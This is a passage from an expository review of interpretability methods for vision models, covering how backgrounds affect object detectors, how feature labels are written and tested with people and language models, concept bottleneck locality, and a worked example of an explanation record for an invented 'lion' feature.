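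Other researchers have trained models specifically to infer missing objects. *Context Matters* (2025) trains a model by having it fill in whole hidden objects. In a single example, the model reconstructed a missing dog from an image of a person holding a leash, while a model trained on randomly hidden patches produced nothing recognisable. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) trains a small network to predict which of COCO's 80 classes belongs in an erased region. Both papers show that surroundings contain usable information about a missing object, but a model trained for another purpose may not use it.

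*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) screens out cases where the model could infer an object from its surroundings. The researchers erase one object from each COCO photograph and check whether the model still detects it. If it does, the original photograph is not evidence that the model located the object from the object's own pixels. The same check would work for a feature. If a "lion" feature still fires at the same spot after an inpainter has replaced the lion with grass, the surroundings are enough to activate it, provided the inpainter left no trace of the lion, such as its mane or shadow.

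### Context in detectors and segmenters

Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as name it, on 1,079 COCO photographs that each contained a single object. They replaced each background with natural scenes that had no detectable objects. The detectors missed 90% to 227% more objects than in the original photographs, while false alarms fell by 33% to 61%. When the detectors failed, they usually didn't report the object at all and seldom gave it a wrong name.

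These percentages are relative, and a detector that misses few objects can easily double its misses. Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore also counted the objects with at least one candidate box in roughly the right place, however low its confidence. On the least compatible fifth of backgrounds, this count fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. The background had its effect when the detector proposed boxes, before the final score.

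They measured compatibility by how often an object turns up in a type of scene:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o, p) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

$P(o,p)$ is the share of images that show scene type $p$ and contain object $o$. $P(o)$ is the share that contain $o$, and $P(p)$ is the share that show $p$. The value is 0 if the object and scene appear together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they do so more often. A pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with a pub interior, and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

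Detection was best on moderately compatible backgrounds, where the number of objects with a candidate box fell by 3.6%, compared with 9.9% on the most compatible ones. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn exact patterns of scale, lighting and position for familiar pairings, and that a pasted object doesn't match them. People also did badly when Zhang and colleagues pasted small objects into scenes where they would normally appear.

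Pasting cannot fully explain the pattern, because a weaker version appeared in untouched photographs. In these, a standard accuracy score was 23% to 35% lower for the least compatible pairs than for the middle group, and 6% to 14% lower for the most compatible pairs. But untouched photographs also differ in other ways. For example, a fork in a dining room may be smaller and more crowded than a fork somewhere unusual.

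This peak in the middle seems to conflict with the steady decline that Bersch and colleagues found, but the two studies measured relatedness differently. When Bersch and colleagues changed their measure, their curve fell and rose instead of declining steadily. Neither shape should be treated as the general rule until researchers test both measures on the same models and images.

Other objects can also serve as context. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced backgrounds with a solid colour, misses rose by only 13% on average, but the images kept all their original objects, so a plate on plain blue still had a fork and a glass beside it.

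Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, traced such effects to single channels. They studied two detectors and two segmentation models, which label every pixel. They used relevance propagation to divide the credit for a prediction among a layer's channels, then traced each channel's share back to the pixels. A channel's *context score* is the fraction of its positive credit that lands outside the object. One segmentation model relied partly on a channel for vertical bars to outline a horse, and the bars were part of a hurdle.

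To check the scores, Dreyer and colleagues covered the backgrounds with grey, noise or random colours and measured how much each channel's contribution changed. This change correlated with the context score at between 0.55 and 0.80 in the four models. Scores calculated from activation maps were less accurate and much too high. For example, a channel for giraffe skin fires on every giraffe in a picture, including those irrelevant to the box in question.

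In Dreyer and colleagues' clearest case, one detector found a frisbee in a photograph with a dog, relying partly on channels for dogs. After they painted the dog out, the detector missed the frisbee. In a second test, they left the photographs unchanged and switched off the dog channels. The frisbee score fell by about 6% when a dog was present and hardly changed otherwise.

Training data can explain why the detection of some objects depends more on context than that of others. In COCO, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Switching off the person channels hurt surfboard detection more than switching off the surfboard channels hurt person detection. Zlotnikov and colleagues reduced this kind of dependence by adding about 11,000 edited images to a detector's training set. The retrained detector missed 9% to 21% fewer objects in ordinary photographs,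 depending on the type of edit.

### Why a background effect need not involve a given feature

The frisbee detection clearly depended on context, but the dog channels could be entirely local. They may fire wherever a dog appears, and a crop of a dog might be enough to explain them. The dependence arises when a later layer uses evidence for a dog as evidence for a frisbee.

An invented example shows how much a classifier's answer can change while a feature's activation stays the same. Suppose the classifier's score for "lion" is the activation of a mane feature plus half the activation of a grass feature, and its score for "sandbar" is the activation of a sand feature.

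| | Mane | Grass | Sand | "Lion" score | "Sandbar" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion on savannah | 6 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Lion on beach | 6 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The answer changes from "lion" to "sandbar", but the mane feature is at 6 both times. Even with no grass feature, the probability of "lion" would fall on the beach, because a classifier's probabilities add up to 1 and the probability of "sandbar" has risen. Conversely, if the mane feature dropped from 6 to 4 on a background that didn't strongly favor another class, the answer would still be "lion", and a test of predictions would not detect the change.

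Measuring the object's description gets closer but has a similar weakness, because a descriptor combines all the features at the object's patches. Suppose it contains an object feature with value 3 and a savannah feature with value 4. On the beach, the object feature is still 3, the savannah feature is 0 and a beach feature is 4. The cosine similarity between the two descriptors is

$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 4 \times 0 + 0 \times 4}{5 \times 5} = 0.36$$

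although the object feature has not changed at all. A low retention score in the Keyhole Aperture Probe could arise in the same way, from a minority of features that store information about the scene at the object's patches.

Dreyer and colleagues came closest to testing individual features, since they measured each channel separately while disturbing the background. But they measured how much each channel contributed to a detection, which can change even when the channel's activation doesn't, because a later layer may use the channel differently.

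A direct test would change the background behind an object and measure one feature's pre-ReLU activation at the object's patches. If a "lion" feature stays near 8 on savannah, grey, a beach and a carpet, the background has little influence on it, even if the classifier's answer changes. If it falls to 3 on every background except savannah, the feature partly depends on the background, which a crop of the lion would leave out. Saving the whole activation map each time would show whether the feature also fires on patches around the lion, and repeating the test with the lion erased would show whether the background alone activates it.

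## Writing the explanation and checking that people can use it

After running these tests, a researcher summarizes the results in a label, usually only a few words long. Most people who use the label will never see the crops or measurements behind it. Its quality depends on what the writer looked at, and the best way to check it is to test whether readers can use it to predict how the feature will respond.

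### Labels from crops and labels from whole images

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, automated the writing of explanations with Describe-and-Dissect. The method cuts out the areas where a channel fires strongly and adds these crops to the image collection. It then takes the pictures, cropped or whole, with the highest average activation. A captioning model describes each picture, and GPT-3.5 Turbo condenses the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator makes ten new pictures for each candidate. The method chooses the label whose pictures activate the channel strongly and resemble the original ones.

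Bai and colleagues describe two ResNet-50 channels for which the crops were not enough. For a channel in the first group of layers, the crops suggested only "blue", while the whole images suggested "aquatic". For a channel in the third group, the crops were so small that the captioning model tended to produce irrelevant descriptions, and the whole images made "canine" more evident.

"Canine" is plausible, because the theoretical receptive field in the third group is wider than the image. "Aquatic" is more doubtful. At the end of the first group, each position depends on a square only 35 pixels wide, which can hold some blue or a few ripples but not a seascape. Photographs taken at sea or under water contain a lot of blue, so they would rank highly even if the channel only detected blue. Pictures of a blue wall and a muddy river would help decide between "aquatic" and "blue". The generated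 pictures might not, because an image generator will probably make an aquatic scene blue.

Using whole images therefore tends to produce labels for things that only appear alongside the evidence. When Bai and colleagues left out the crops, the captions included details unrelated to the channel. A captioning model given the whole lion photograph will probably mention the savannah, and if most of the top images show lions, the label may include "savannah".

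The choice of images to search also affects the labels. In a network trained on satellite pictures, Describe-and-Dissect gave labels about fishing to 41.65% of the channels in the last group of layers. Removing all of these channels did not change the network's accuracy, which stayed at 95.26%. Bai and colleagues searched a mixture of satellite pictures and everyday photographs, so "fishing" may describe photographs unlike anything the network was trained to classify.

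Crowd workers preferred these labels to those from three older methods, rating them an average of 4.15 on a five-point scale for ResNet-50, compared with 3.67 for the next best method. But they were rating whether a label described most of the ten pictures they saw, so "aquatic" would score well if all ten showed water, even if the channel responded only to blue. The ratings in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* have a similar limit. Sixteen students answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each feature was interpretable, which shows whether they saw a pattern but not whether the feature responds to that pattern.

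Labels written by people aren't a reliable standard for judging automatic labels either. Bai and colleagues took an existing collection of three human descriptions per channel, selected 103 channels on which at least two annotators roughly agreed, and measured how closely the automatic labels matched the human ones. Labelling every channel "depictions" scored higher on average than any of the labelling methods, on all three measures of similarity.

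### Predicting activations from captions of patches

A stricter test is to hide the activations and see whether someone can predict them from the label. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted such a test from language models to vision SAEs and had a language model make the predictions.

They divided each image into a four-by-four grid, and a captioning model described the texture, shapes and colours in each of the 16 squares separately. For each feature, they took the ten images with the highest average activation. Gemma, a language model, received the captions from five of these images, along with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a one-sentence explanation. It then predicted the activations in ten new images, using only this explanation and the images' captions. The new images were the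 other five from the top ten and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested three vision models with three types of SAE and three image collections, using up to 200 features for each of the 27 combinations. The average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In a control on one combination, shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depended on the captions' descriptions of each square.

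Captioning the squares separately assumes that each square's contents are enough to explain its activation. Suppose a feature fires on a wooden floor only when pills are elsewhere in the picture. Two squares captioned "wooden floor" could then have activations of 8 and 0, and no prediction from the captions could get both right. The feature would score badly and seem uninterpretable, although "floor in a scene with spilled pills" would describe it well. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed grid doesn't account for the scene. They also note that poor captions or a weak language model can cause a low score, so a low score doesn't show that a feature has no clear meaning.

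The selection of features and the size of the squares also affect the scores. Each square covers a dozen or more of the model's patches. The researchers averaged the activations within each square, which heavily dilutes the activation of a feature that fires on a single patch. They also chose the features with the highest average activation, which favours those that fire over large areas.

A high score doesn't guarantee the right label either. For one feature in a collection of bird photographs, Gemma's explanation was green vegetation, particularly leaves, grass and plants, and it scored 0.76. But one of the squares Gemma had seen, captioned as blue and white sky, had an activation of 6, as high as a square showing a green leaf and higher than one showing grass. Unless the caption was wrong, the feature may respond to the bird's surroundings in general. The "vegetation" label would still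 predict well, because many birds are photographed in front of leaves and grass. Testing the feature on birds against bare rock or a plain wall would show whether it needs vegetation.

### Predicting which part of an image matters

People can be good at recognising the images that strongly activate a feature without knowing what in them activates it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people examples that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it. Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, 82% when they were synthetic images that an algorithm had adjusted to maximise the activation, and close to the chance level of 50% without examples.

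We can learn little about crops from this result, because the two photographs differed throughout. Someone who has seen nine roaring lions can choose a tenth over a teapot without knowing whether the mouth, the mane or the grass matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore showed people two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would activate the channel more.

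The covers were squares of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, filled with the average colour of the pixels they hid. For each photograph, the researchers tried every possible position, then put one cover where it left the activation highest and the other where it left it lowest. To choose correctly, a participant had to work out what the examples had in common and see which copy still showed it.

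The channels came from nine layers of InceptionV1, and the measured activation was the average over the whole activation map. Each of five groups of 50 online participants saw a different kind of example:

| Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for one patch | 66–67% |

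All four kinds of example helped, but none was significantly better than the others. Someone who saw no examples could score 63% by always choosing the copy with less of the main object covered, or by always choosing the copy with the plainer area covered. Scores with examples were only about four or five percentage points higher.

The blurred photographs come closest to showing a crop in its original place. Zimmermann and colleagues expected them to help by directing people to the most important part of each image, but people did about as well with unaltered photographs. Pointing to a patch evidently doesn't help people see what about it matters, or whether something else matters too.

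The task itself may have limited the scores. Two of the researchers, who had designed the test, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two covers differed more in their effects on the activation, and it varied greatly between channels. A square cover often hides only part of the relevant evidence, which makes the correct answer less obvious. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that people learn which pixels a feature depends on by looking at top images.

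Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) reused the task with newer networks in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They developed a way to make synthetic images with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs, and tested 174 people on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. People predicted the effect of the covers better with these images than with the older kind, which were not significantly better than no examples. The transformer was harder to predict than the two convolutional networks. The study used only the networks' final outputs, each of which stands for a class such as "white shark", so it doesn't show whether the new images help people predict features inside a network.

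Other researchers have scaled up the easier task of choosing between different photographs. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) summarises a study of 720 features from nine models, which found that more capable models were not necessarily more interpretable. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra replaces the human participants and predicts which of two images activates an SAE feature more, over 5,000 pairs for each combination of model and image collection. The explanations include the most activating images with the active patches marked, the least activating images, and reconstructions of the most activating images with the feature strengthened or weakened. The least activating images could help rule out labels that are too broad. However, the researchers first removed features that activated more strongly on backgrounds, so the scores exclude many of the features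 that a crop is most likely to misrepresent.

### How a heat map on the background misleads people

Chiaburu and colleagues also tested people, and some answers show how a correct heat map can lead to a wrong conclusion. They kept the responses of 16 participants, who saw bird photographs with a low, medium or high activation marked on each square. One feature fired on branches and the other on water. Most participants identified the right concept, and their predictions for new images correlated with the actual activations at an average of 0.51 and 0.63. Gemma, working from captions, scored 0.66 and 0.88 on the same features.

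But several participants described what the model was doing, even though the numbers showed only where one of 12,288 features was active. One wrote that the model "pays most attention to the water", another thought it was attending to the animal's surroundings, and a third suggested that the activation around the bird might relate to its habitat or size.

Even if a feature is active on the water, the model may not use the water to recognise the bird. The water may not cause the activation, since an "Elsewhere" concept would produce a similar map while depending on the bird. The feature may also have no effect on the model's answer, which the researcher could test by switching the feature off. In this study there was no answer to affect, because Chiaburu and colleagues had not attached a classifier to the features.

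A sentence beside the map could prevent some of these mistakes: "The colours show where this feature is active, not which pixels activate it or whether the model uses it." None of these studies tested such a warning, but it is easy to add.

### Concepts that use pixels outside the named part

A *concept bottleneck model* scores a list of concepts named in advance, such as "black beak" and "striped wing", then calculates the class from a weighted sum of the scores. A user will naturally assume that the "black beak" score depends on the beak.

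Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, found that a model's score for a concept is often not based on the part of the image the concept names. On a photograph of a hamster, two existing models, LfCBM and VLG-CBM, based their score for "pink mouth" on the area around the eye. Both models learn their concepts with the help of other AI models instead of human annotations, but Jeon and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found the same problem in models trained on human annotations. In the basic design they describe, the network averages its features over the whole image before scoring the concepts, so nothing forces it to score "pink mouth" from the mouth. It can use the eyes instead if they predict a pink mouth well enough.

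Their own model, LCBM, adds a penalty for using the wrong region. It learns one reference vector, or prototype, for each concept. During training, CLIP compares small squares of the image with the concept names, which guides the prototype for "black beak" towards squares that show black beaks. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{local}} = \sum_{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V_k \,\|\, M_k\big)$$

Here $V_k$ measures how much each position contributes to the score for concept $k$, and $M_k$ measures how closely each position matches the prototype for $k$. The penalty is small when the contributions come from positions that closely match the prototype.

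To test the result, Jeon and colleagues blacked out a box around the named part and measured how much of the concept's score remained. If the score depended on the part, it should fall sharply.

| Model | Score left, birds | Score left, other animals | Score left, skin lesions | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfCBM | 87% | 94% | 81% | 73.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 90% | 99% | 89% | 76.5% |
| LCBM | 79% | 88% | 66% | 75.2% |

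LCBM depended more on the named parts in all three collections, with similar accuracy. But even its bird concepts kept 79% of their score after the part was covered with a black box. This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the researchers passed each score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes values into the range 0 to 1. If the raw score falls by half, from 3 to 1.5, the result falls only from 0.95 to 0.82, which leaves 86%. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the percentages. The black boxes also have the usual drawbacks of filling in part of an image.

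On birds, localisation was better on most measures when CLIP examined squares of 56 pixels rather than 32. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to CLIP being unable to tell which part the smaller squares showed. A method for making concepts local still needs crops large enough to be recognisable.

### Checking whether the explanation adds up

An explanation can also fail after each concept has a sensible label, if the concepts together don't account for the model's answer. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, studied methods such as ACE and CRAFT, which explain a class with a list of concepts and the importance of each one. They argue that a reader should be able to multiply the strength of each concept in an image by its importance, add up the results, and get close to the model's score for the class:

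$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}$$

Here $c_{i,k}$ is the strength of concept $k$ for class $i$, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the reconstructed score. This simple stand-in for the model is called a *surrogate*. Their measure, SURF, compares the surrogate's output with the model's for every class, not just the predicted one.

To check the SURF measure, Kumar and Ahuja started with a perfect explanation, taken from the weights of the model's own final layer, and then randomised it. SURF's error in the class probabilities, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1, was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances, and 0.883 when the concepts were random too. An older measure still gave a perfect score with random importances because it never used them. Another measure reproduced the model's top answer for only 9% of images with the perfect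 explanation but for almost 98% with the random one. This measure trains a small network to fill in what the explanation lacks, and that network can learn to reproduce the model's answers without relying on the explanation.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 classifier, with five concepts per class. The error ranged from 0.195 for an SAE to 0.932 for the worst method. CRAFT's surrogate gave the same top answer as the model for 90.6% of images, but its error was 0.878, so the probabilities were badly wrong even when the top class was right. This test is demanding for CRAFT, which estimates importance from how sensitive the output is to each concept and doesn't present the values as terms of a sum. But a reader who sees numbers beside a list of concepts may well assume that they add up.

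Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests as a measure of faithfulness because the altered input can be unlike the model's training data, and there is no sure way to delete one concept without affecting others. SURF avoids both problems because it leaves the image untouched. But it works only on the final layer, where the output is a weighted sum, so it can't assess a feature in the middle of a network. It also doesn't test the labels, so swapping "beak" and "wing" would leave the SURF score unchanged. Checking a label still requires changing the image or finding new images that distinguish one possible meaning from another.

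### A filled-in explanation record

A short label can't include all this evidence, so it helps to publish the evidence with the label. The record below is for the invented lion feature, and its numbers are also invented. Unless stated otherwise, they are typical activations for 20 photographs whose original activation was about 8.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Where it fires | On or beside the mouth in 56 of 60 photographs |
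| Mouth alone | 2.4 on grey, 2.9 on a blurred background |
| Mouth covered | 1.2, compared with 7.8 when the cover is on the grass |
| Mouth, eyes and nose alone | 7.5 |
| Mouth visible, other parts covered | 3.1 without the eyes, 4.4 without the nose |
| New backgrounds, whole animal kept | 7.6 on grey, 7.7 on a beach, 7.4 on a carpet |
| Savannah with the animal erased | 0.3 |
| Other pictures with open mouths | 7.4 for shouting people, 7.7 for barking dogs, 6.2 for yawning cats |
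| Near misses | 0.9 for snarls with a closed mouth, 0.3 for open handbags |
| Range of activations tested | 60 photographs spread evenly from 0 to 10, with no clear pattern below 2 |
| Not tested | Drawings, faces in profile, very small faces, objects that might suppress the feature |
| Label | "Open-mouthed face, human or animal", for activations above 2 |

The crops alone suggested "open mouth", but the mouth has a sufficiency of only 0.30. "Roaring lion" is too narrow, because people and dogs activate the feature almost as strongly. "Aggression" doesn't fit, because yawning cats activate it and closed-mouth snarls don't. The label can leave out the backgrounds because they make so little difference.

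To check that people can use the label, the researcher shows them two copies of each new photograph, one with the eyes covered and one with an equally large area of the body covered. People choose the copy they think activates the feature more. Suppose they are right 84% of the time with the label "open-mouthed face", 58% with "open mouth" and 55% with no label. The mouth is visible in both copies, so "open mouth" barely helps them choose, but they can infer from "open-mouthed face" that the eyes matter.

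The record also shows where the label is unreliable. For example, an activation of 1.5 on a cartoon lion doesn't justify concluding that the feature has detected an open-mouthed face, because the researcher tested no drawings and found no pattern in activations that weak.
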